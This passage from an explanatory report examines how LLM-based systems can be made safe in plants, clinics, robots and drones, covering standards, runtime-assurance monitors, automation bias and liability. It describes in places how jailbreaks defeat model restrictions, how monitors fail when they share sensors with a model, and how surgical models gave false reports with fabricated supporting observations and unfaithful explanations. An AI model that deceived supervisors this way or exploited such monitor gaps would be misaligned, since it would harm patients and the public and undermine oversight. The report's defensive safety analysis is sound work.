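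For other industries, TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, and extra methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, TR 5469 identifies no methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. An LLM that decided when to cut the pump's power would probably belong in Class III today. The same LLM could summarise maintenance notes without raising this problem if engineers isolated it so that it could not affect the safety function.

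A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, AI and functional-safety experts are writing it together, and it will apply to all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part, which covers the requirements, as a project in *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC record, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

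IEC 61508 is also changing. The software part of its third edition reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to the record for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The new edition's scope will clarify the position of AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The scope statements for TR 5469, TS 22440 and ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention language models. These documents cover LLMs only as a kind of machine learning, so manufacturers have to work out for themselves how to specify and judge open-ended text.

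### Nobody proved the old systems either

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that no surgeon, driver or night-shift operator has completed 30 million supervised hours without a dangerous mistake. Conventional software did not meet this standard before use either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even though the standard also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. The insulin trial suggests that demanding full proof from AI alone could also do harm, because most patients in ordinary care did not have their glucose under control.

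The alternative is a comparative standard, such as the principle of *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good") listed in TR 5469. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this reasoning for robotic surgery, where human surgeons were known to be quite prone to failure and a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

Such a standard makes testing practical where current performance is poor. Suppose clinicians make a harmful dosing error in one decision out of 200. About 600 representative decisions without a harmful error would show with 95 percent confidence that a model does no worse. A model replacing a cheap float switch that fails once in 1,000 demands would need 3,000 representative trials without a failure to show that it is as reliable as the switch.

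A fair comparison requires a measured error rate for the existing arrangement, and both arrangements must be tested on the same cases. Results from a model tested only on clear scans cannot show that it is better than radiologists who also read blurred ones. The comparison should also cover complete arrangements, such as the model with its reviewer against the clinician with the usual alarms.

Average error rates can mislead when a model is compared with clinicians. Suppose 10,000 patients each receive one dose a day. Clinicians who err once in 200 decisions make about 50 errors a day, scattered among the patients. A model that gave every patient the wrong dose on one day in 400, and the right dose on the others, would have half the average error rate, but it would harm up to 10,000 people at once and could overwhelm hospitals. A comparative standard therefore has to limit how many errors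 can occur in a single day as well as the average error rate.

AI compares less favourably with older software than with people. Engineers had other reasons to trust older software, including simple designs and small changes to versions that had already worked for years, and neither of these applies to a new foundation model.

A large fleet can supply evidence that no laboratory can, because 100,000 devices in use accumulate 30 million hours in less than two weeks. But if the true rate of dangerous failures were ten times the limit, about 30 would occur in that time, and the manufacturer would learn of them only if somebody noticed and reported them. Gathering evidence this way is defensible when a separate safeguard keeps most failures from hurting anyone, or when the existing treatment would have done more harm over the same period.

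## Can a simple safety mechanism contain a model that cannot be trusted?

Engineers do not have to prove that a model is safe if they can prove that a separate mechanism will stop it in time. Runtime assurance uses a simple, verified mechanism to check a complex controller during operation and override it near a safety limit. The float switch at the top of the corrosive tank is a very basic example.

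### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller that nobody can verify runs the process, and a simpler, verified controller, which performs less well, serves as the backup. A monitor checks the state of the process, and a switching rule determines when the backup takes over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers safely on critical systems, and that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

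Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that is verified and a fast one that is not. Checking that a list is in order is much quicker than sorting it, so the computer runs the fast program, checks the result, and uses the slow program if the result is wrong or late. A verified component also prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or altering items. The final list is then always correct, no matter how the unverified sorting is done.

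Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state that a command would leave the system in. If a simple second controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is complex, while its second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the second controller can handle.

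*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to foundation models and describes it as separating capability from authority. The model can propose anything, but it keeps control only while the safety conditions hold. The safety argument then doesn't depend on how often the model fails, so the owner avoids testing the model for millions of hours. The owner still needs evidence about the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but engineers can make these small enough to test thoroughly or prove correct.

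### How early must the switch come?

This argument is sound only if the switch comes early enough. The simple controller must be able to keep the system within the limit from any state the system could reach before that controller takes over.

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m and an AI controls the flow into it. The inlet pipe can raise the level by at most 0.2 m a minute. The monitor reads the level once a minute, and the simple controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes two minutes. In the worst case, the level passes the switch point just after a reading. One minute then goes by before the next reading, and two more before the valve is shut. The level can rise 0.6 m in those three minutes, so

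switch point = 10 − 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 9.4 m.

The calculation uses the pipe's maximum flow, regardless of what the AI usually requests, so it also covers a model that an attacker has poisoned or taken over. The calculation fails if it omits any route by which the AI can raise the level. For example, if the AI could also open a second inlet of the same size, the level could rise 1.2 m in three minutes and reach 10.6 m.

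Now suppose that the level sensor reads 0.5 m low. When the reading reaches 9.4 m, the true level is already 9.9 m, and it can reach 10.5 m before the valve closes. The tank overflows even though the monitor, the switching rule and the valve all worked as designed. Engineers can allow for a known error by switching earlier:

switch point = limit − fastest rise × (time between readings + time to act) − largest sensor error.

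For this sensor, the switch point would be 8.9 m. If the sensor could stick at half full, no practical allowance would be large enough, and the tank would need a second sensor.

Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, which must also run on time and keep working through every fault its designers assumed possible. A monitor that shares a small computer with a language model might not run on time if the model used all the processing power.

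### Related safeguards in a plant

Many process plants already have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that acts when a measurement crosses a limit. It often shuts the process down, whereas Simplex keeps the process running under a simpler controller. The safety instrumented system protects the plant from the AI only if the two systems are truly separate.

One-way data flow removes the AI's route back to the equipment. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the plant for the AI to use, without giving the AI standing access to the plant's network. The strictest form is a hardware link with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so neither the model nor an attacker who takes it over can use that link to command a pump. A person has to carry the model's advice back into the plant, so bad advice can still get in.

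If the AI does need to act, engineers can restrict it to typed commands, meaning a short list of permitted actions with a range and a maximum rate of change for each value. Rate limits also allow a higher switch point. If fixed equipment kept the level in the tank from rising faster than 0.1 m a minute, the switch point could move from 9.4 to 9.7 m. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on authority. An AI may have authority to advise only, to propose actions for a person to approve, or to act alone within fixed limits. Its authority can shrink when the evidence is poor, but the AI cannot extend it by claiming that the situation is urgent.

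CISA and its partners also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They advise owners to set thresholds in advance for when to stop using the AI, such as a fall in its accuracy. Conventional automation is the better fallback for a fast process, and few plants are sure that they could run by hand for more than two days. But maintaining and testing the old controller uses up part of the saving that justified the AI.

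### Language models in charge of a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested several of these safeguards together on a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. Eight conventional control loops ran the process, and a simulated safety instrumented system with 11 interlocks could override any command. Language models supervised the process and could change a target within a set range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliaries such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. They had no access to the interlocks' limits.

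The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. With no model supervising, the plant stopped in 18 of them. An interlock normally caused the stop, so the count mostly measures lost production. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a stop with a model supervising, first with only a basic test of each command's format and range, and then with each of four extra checks.

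| Extra check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| The same model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Written rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

"Repeated decisions" means the model could intervene every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other columns, it acted mainly when something new went wrong. The written rules covered, for example, whether the model had cited real evidence and followed the operating procedure.

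Every model reduced the number of stops, even without an extra check. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little. The larger gains came from adding written rules or simulation to models that had done worse without them. Asking a model to judge its own proposals showed no reliable benefit. In a separate test, the rules blocked a deliberately bad agent in only 12 of 20 cases, so they were far from complete.

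A command within its allowed range can still do harm. When the drum was leaking, GPT-5 nano without an extra check lowered the target for the drum's level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no model intervened. The interlock still worked, so the mistake reduced production but did not breach the safety limit.

Two features of the experiment favoured the safeguards. The interlocks read the true state of the simulated plant, so a faulty sensor could not affect them as it did in the tank example. The simulation also paused while the models made their decisions. Average decision times ranged from 8 to 405 seconds, depending on the model and the check, and the fastest fault stopped the plant in just under seven minutes. In a real plant, the slowest combination would have taken nearly all of that time to make one decision.

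### Robots and drones

Some robot filters use the same reasoning as the tank calculation. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes systems that calculate every state a robot could reach under a proposed plan and discard the plan if any of those states is unsafe.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) corrects the robot's movements instead. It places a filter between a robot arm and a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The filter changes movements that would bring the arm, or anything it is holding, too close to an obstacle. On a benchmark, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1 to 91.2 percent, and the robot also completed more tasks. Safety and usefulness can therefore improve together, perhaps because a collision often spoils the task. However, the filter cut the failure rate only about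 ninefold, from 76.9 to 8.8 percent, and even the lowest safety integrity level requires at least a tenfold reduction.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) tested a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. The designer supplies safety rules and a description of the robot in advance, and the filter changes the model's plan only as much as needed to comply with the rules. The filter reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92.3 percent to under 2.5 percent, with no loss of performance on safe plans.

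*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports flights with real drones, including one in which a geofence, a software boundary on where the drone may fly, rejected a command from the language model. The model then recovered in a single step. The drones also had a radio kill switch that worked independently of the model and its server. The missions were short, so they show that the safeguards can work but not how often they would fail.

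Such safeguards are not yet routine. Al-Refai and colleagues found that research on agents for critical systems often makes only limited use of runtime monitoring and formal verification.

### Harms that no limit catches

A monitor can compare a tank level with a fixed value such as 10 m, but there is no similar value for checking a report that a scan shows no tumour. Zheng and colleagues point out that even "select a safe landing site" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the conditions. Rules can still catch some bad actions that follow from a diagnosis, such as a command that skips a required step, but they can't catch a wrong diagnosis that cites genuine evidence and leads to a permitted action. Misra and colleagues therefore treat holding, verifying and escalating to a person as valid responses to weak evidence, but the model or the rules must first detect that weakness.

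A simple safety mechanism can also accept false but plausible inputs, such as the glucose reading of 180 that should have been 118, or the forged line limit in Thapa and colleagues' grid scenario if the forgery has also reached the company's own records. Steps that each stay within a limit can add up to a large change. Four successive 20 percent increases more than double an insulin dose (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07), so even a separate dosing program like UpDoc's needs a maximum dose as well as a maximum step.

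Many small actions can do harm together even if each one is allowed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a simulated attack on four surveillance vehicles. The monitor on each vehicle reported no violations, while a monitor for the whole mission found three, including a breach of the limit on the group's radio emissions. Similarly, if 10,000 agents each started a 50-kilowatt pump motor as soon as electricity became cheap, every motor would be within its own limit, but demand on the grid would suddenly rise by 500 megawatts. Only the grid operator or the agents' supplier could set a limit on the total.

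*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that driving filters mainly check for collisions and unsafe manoeuvres, and do not check whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to finish its trip.

### When there is no safe state to fall back to

Closing the inlet makes the tank safe. Cutting a drone's motors stops it from flying anywhere else, but it then falls, which may be acceptable over an empty field but not over a crowd. A ventilator needs a backup that keeps the patient breathing, so its simple controller has to do much more than switch something off.

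The fallback can also stop being safe. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers a damaged aircraft. In normal flight, the certified controller takes over when the aircraft reaches that controller's limits, but those limits no longer apply once the aircraft is damaged. Rushby concludes that engineers would then have to verify the complex adaptive controller itself, which Simplex was meant to avoid.

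In four of the OperAItor scenarios, the plant's condenser had lost most of its cooling, and no single permitted action the researchers tried kept the plant within its limits. The best choice was to escalate or shut down in a controlled way. A hospital's power supply, unlike this acetone plant, cannot simply be shut down.

### Monitors that share the model's sensors or network

A safety mechanism can lose most of its protective value if it shares a sensor with the AI. Suppose the AI would overfill the tank ten times a year if nothing stopped it, and a level sensor that reads far too low causes five of those overfills. A separate float switch that fails once in 1,000 demands would allow about one spill a century. A monitor that used the AI's own sensor would miss those five, so the tank would overflow about five times a year.

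Robot tests show the same weakness. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters that received the exact positions of obstacles with filters that worked them out from camera images. Both reduced collisions, but the camera-based filters still had a high collision rate on two of the tasks. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose internal description of the scene leaves out a pedestrian, so that all its later reasoning can be formally correct and still lead to a collision.

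Installing two copies of the monitor doesn't solve this, because both would have the same software faults. *GURU* (2026) reports that, in experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, faults shared by identical copies of software are the main concern for common-cause failure, and the established defence is to use different designs. For the tank, a mechanical float wired directly to the motor is a better second safeguard than another copy of the monitor. The float also has no network connection, so an intruder who falsifies the operators' screens cannot reach it.

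### What the protection costs

Runtime assurance adds the most safety when the harm depends on something measurable, a safe state exists, and the sensors and switch are separate from the AI. The supplier can then replace the model without changing the protection, provided that the new model cannot make the process change faster or access more equipment. A high-level alarm or a maximum dose can therefore justify uses of AI that no amount of testing alone could justify.

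One drawback is that the AI cannot use the full tank. The switch point of 9.4 m puts the top 6 percent out of its reach, and the allowance for sensor error raises that to 11 percent. A valve that closed in 30 seconds would recover some of this capacity, because the switch point could rise to 9.7 m, or 9.2 m with the sensor allowance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that Simplex can let the complex controller operate only in states from which engineers can prove the simple one could recover. A cautious proof therefore excludes some states that are safe. To reduce this loss, they prepare several verified controllers for a mobile robot and choose among them according to the situation.

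Interruptions are another disadvantage. If the AI regained control as soon as the level fell below 9.4 m, it might refill the tank at once, and the valve would keep opening and closing. Jäger and colleagues list this rapid switching, called chattering, as a drawback of filters that correct each command. The interlocks in OperAItor avoided chattering by staying on until the measurement was well inside the limit and a reset request arrived. For example, one tripped at a reactor pressure of 4.00 bar and could not reset until the pressure was below 3.80 bar. The gap between the trip and reset pressures protects the equipment but keeps the process restricted for longer.

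Safety and usefulness conflict most when something has already gone wrong, because the operator then most wants help and the simple controller is closest to taking over. If the tank's alarm sounds at 9.0 m and the simple controller takes over at 9.4 m, the AI has at most two minutes to find a remedy while the level is rising at full speed. Several of the combinations in OperAItor took longer than that to make a single decision. With the allowance for the faulty sensor, the simple controller takes over at 8.9 m, before the alarm sounds.

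## Do human supervisors catch the AI's mistakes, and who answers for those they miss?

A fixed limit cannot catch a wrong diagnosis or a plausible but mistaken repair plan, so owners usually ask a person to approve such output. Approval protects people only if the supervisor has enough time, the skill to judge the output, information that did not come from the AI, and real power to refuse. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of AI output. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

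### Clinicians given wrong advice on purpose

Researchers measure automation bias by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI and its weaknesses, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

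Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole drop came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

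Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether an assistant that gives some wrong advice is worse than no assistant. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

Expertise helps supervisors catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

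| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong so often, but rarer errors could be harder to catch because the reader has less reason to expect them. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more training gave strong protection against the AI's errors.

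People outside medicine also follow AI recommendations without checking them. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport for a diverted flight. The AI recommended Hanover, which fitted the company's preferences but was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who received a recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic there, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support.

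### What happens in working clinics

Planted errors show what people can miss, but not how often they miss errors at work. The best evidence on that comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where staff could ask GPT-4o to comment on their notes before finalising them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, of which 37 raised major concerns. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

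Human review therefore stopped 42 percent of the harmful advice and missed 58 percent. The remaining protection in the corrosive tank calculation failed far less often, once in 1,000 demands.

Even the 42 percent may overstate how well the reviewers caught harmful advice. Clinicians changed something because of the model in only 38 percent of all consultations, so they acted on its harmful advice more often than on its advice in general. They may have needed more help in those cases. But the figures provide no evidence that they were filtering out harmful suggestions, and in some of the 48 cases a busy clinician may have avoided the harmful advice only by ignoring the whole response.

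A trial of a different chatbot, which prepares patients' referrals to specialists, is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's report with notes by those who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, so the physicians evidently did not copy the reports wholesale. The comparison could still miss an occasional wrong fact that a physician accepted.

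### Seconds to respond

Drivers of partly automated cars have very little time to correct the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over when the car asks them to. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

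Much of this research uses simulators, but real-road data from four manufacturers gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds. In most studies a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest, so a warning timed for the average driver will come too late for them. However, drivers may treat very early warnings as false alarms.

A driver who has begun to turn the wheel may not yet understand what is happening. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many interventions with driver-assistance systems happen without a request from the car to take over, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

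Control-room operators may have minutes to respond, but they have more information to read. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest of three scenarios, the cooling failed and alarms flooded the screen. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague on the plant floor was supposed to have fixed the fault. Amazu and colleagues warn that operators who have spent long periods only watching an automated plant may not know enough about its condition to act correctly when the automation fails.

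### Too many alarms

AI can cause alarm overload as well as relieve it. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps every day, catches every real fault and wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy pumps. If a real fault occurs once every ten days, operators receive about 100 false alarms for each true one. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every fault. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

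People who receive many warnings may also ignore good ones. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial at the Kenyan clinics, in which the model showed a red alert when it classified the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716. Possible causes include alert fatigue and full waiting rooms.

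### Do people lose the skill to check?

A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of its quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a tool (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

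The study counted only examinations done without AI. Zhou (2025) reviews it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* and confirms the main result, that doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so it is unclear whether the doctors missed more of these growths, which matter most.

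The critics doubt that AI was the cause. Zhou notes that the two patient groups differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani says the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

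A Norwegian trial offers a way to reconcile these views. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
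|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group became clearly better or worse after losing the tool. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. Their drop in performance may have come from a temporary habit of waiting for the AI's marker, which fades once the AI is gone for good. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, which supports this explanation. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a Japanese study also gave reassuring results.

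Even a temporary habit of relying on AI matters to a hospital when the tool fails suddenly, because its doctors will have been using it until then. In their letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. They do not think every lost skill harms patients, since doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may inspect the bowel more completely. The same practice and record-keeping would suit plant operators, who also need to run some equipment by hand when the AI is unavailable.

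### Why the model's reasons may not help

Asking the AI to explain itself may not reveal a mistake, because an LLM generates its explanation just as it generates its answer, and the explanation need not describe how the model arrived at that answer. The surgical models that falsely reported bleeding also gave false observations to support it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

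*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent evidence that explanations of an AI's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify independently.

An AI's explanation is more useful if it refers to something that people can check outside the model. If the AI says "The bearing has been 12 degrees hotter than its neighbour since Monday", a technician can check the temperatures with a thermometer, whereas the technician has to trust the AI if it says only that "the vibration pattern suggests bearing wear".

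### Designs that helped

Some designs do improve supervision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmarks, and a traffic light for each case based on the average rating from three LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points.

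The traffic light gives the physician a reason to check particular cases more closely, which a general warning that AI makes mistakes does not. The trial tested both cues together, so either could have produced the gain. If all three LLMs made the same mistake, the case would still get a green light.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order in which clinician and AI give their assessments affects clinicians' scores. Seventy clinicians used a version of GPT-4 that listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, with a critique of each. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources alone, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first. The last two scores did not differ significantly.

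This trial gives little support to the seemingly sensible advice that clinicians should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who committed first. However, nobody had planted errors in the AI's answers, and the AI alone scored 87 percent, so agreeing with it tended to raise a clinician's score. The order could matter more when the AI is wrong.

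The trial also found that the AI's opinion was not always independent of the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A clinician could mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. The software should therefore generate its opinion before it receives the clinician's, even if it displays that opinion later.

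In the experiment with pilots, six of eight relied too much on a plain recommendation, compared with four and three for the two alternatives. The groups were too small to show that either alternative worked better than the plain recommendation.

### The power to refuse, and who takes the blame

A supervisor may spot an error and still let it through. Allan Tucker, quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI must defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer. Managers can unintentionally add to this pressure. For example, if operators can approve a new stop level for a pump with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, a tired operator will reject fewer proposed changes.

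The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. That person may have had little control over what happened. Amazon attributed its December outage to "user error", and Medtronic attributed some reports of missed heart rhythms to "user confusion". Both explanations may be correct, but neither is enough without evidence that the users could reasonably have prevented the problem.

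Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is hard to divide because several parties contribute to one failure. Suppose an insulin app transcribes "one eighteen" as 180 and raises the dose. One company supplied the speech model, another built the app, a clinic chose the dosing rule, and the patient tapped "confirm".

One view is that the clinic is responsible, because it knows the patient and decided to use the app. Holding clinics responsible gives them a reason to supervise closely, but they cannot inspect the model. Another view is that the app's maker is responsible, because it chose the model, tested the app with it and can correct the fault for everyone. The maker may reply that the model's supplier changed something without warning, and the supplier may reply that it never offered the model for medical use.

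One reason to hold the manufacturer responsible for a fault like this one is that it can prevent the fault with less effort than patients can. If each of 10,000 patients spent ten seconds a day double-checking a reading, they would spend about 28 hours a day in total, while the manufacturer could add a connected meter or a better check once. The clinic should still answer for what it controls, such as ignoring a recall or setting an unsuitable maximum dose. The supplier should answer for undisclosed changes and known defects.

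Uncertainty about these duties also slows the response to an incident. In Thapa and colleagues' grid scenario, the company struggles to contain the damage partly because responsibility is unclear between vendor and operator. If each waits for the other to withdraw a corrupted notice, the assistant keeps using it.

### People who cannot opt out

Patients can decline to use an insulin app, and 11 patients withdrew from the Kenyan trial, but a household cannot opt out of having an AI set the chlorine level in its tap water, because everyone on the same pipe gets the same water. Pedestrians also have not agreed to share a junction with a robotaxi.

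For AI in such services, collective consent is more workable than asking each resident. An elected council or public regulator would approve the use after the operator had published the AI's purpose, its error record and a way to complain. Someone who puts individual choice first would instead keep AI out until people have a real alternative, but nobody asked residents to consent to the previous controller, and one household's refusal could deny its neighbours a safer supply. Collective consent is still weaker than personal consent, since a majority can accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority.

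### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

An average error rate can conceal such a risk. If a model errs in 1 percent of cases for nine-tenths of the population and in 11 percent for the rest, its overall error rate is only 2 percent. Local conditions can cause such differences. In the Kenyan clinics, GPT-4o flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although Agweyu and colleagues considered it normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A supervisor in Nairobi could correct that error, but one who relied on a textbook from a low-lying country might not.

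Equal error rates are not enough to show that a tool is fair. Suppose a triage tool catches 90 percent of real emergencies and wrongly flags 10 percent of other patients in each of two groups. If 20 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second have an emergency, 69 percent of alerts are correct in the first group but only 32 percent in the second. Staff may then learn to take the second group's alerts less seriously. Separate alert thresholds could bring these figures closer together, but the tool would then miss a larger share of emergencies in one group. Even with more data, someone would have to decide which inequality does less harm.

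### The harm of holding back a better system

Requiring human approval can also hurt people. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that in the trial of voice-based insulin dosing, patients with the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days in ordinary care. It describes a *JAMA* essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician is likely to make the results worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

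The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians take the opposite position, that AI should support physicians' decisions and not replace them. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in AI companies. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's score of 87 percent was not significantly higher than that of the clinicians who worked with it. Real patients may gain less than test scores suggest. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others, and after adjustment the difference was compatible with no effect.

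Simple arithmetic shows when a supervisor helps. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and s the share of correct outputs that the supervisor spoils. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s.

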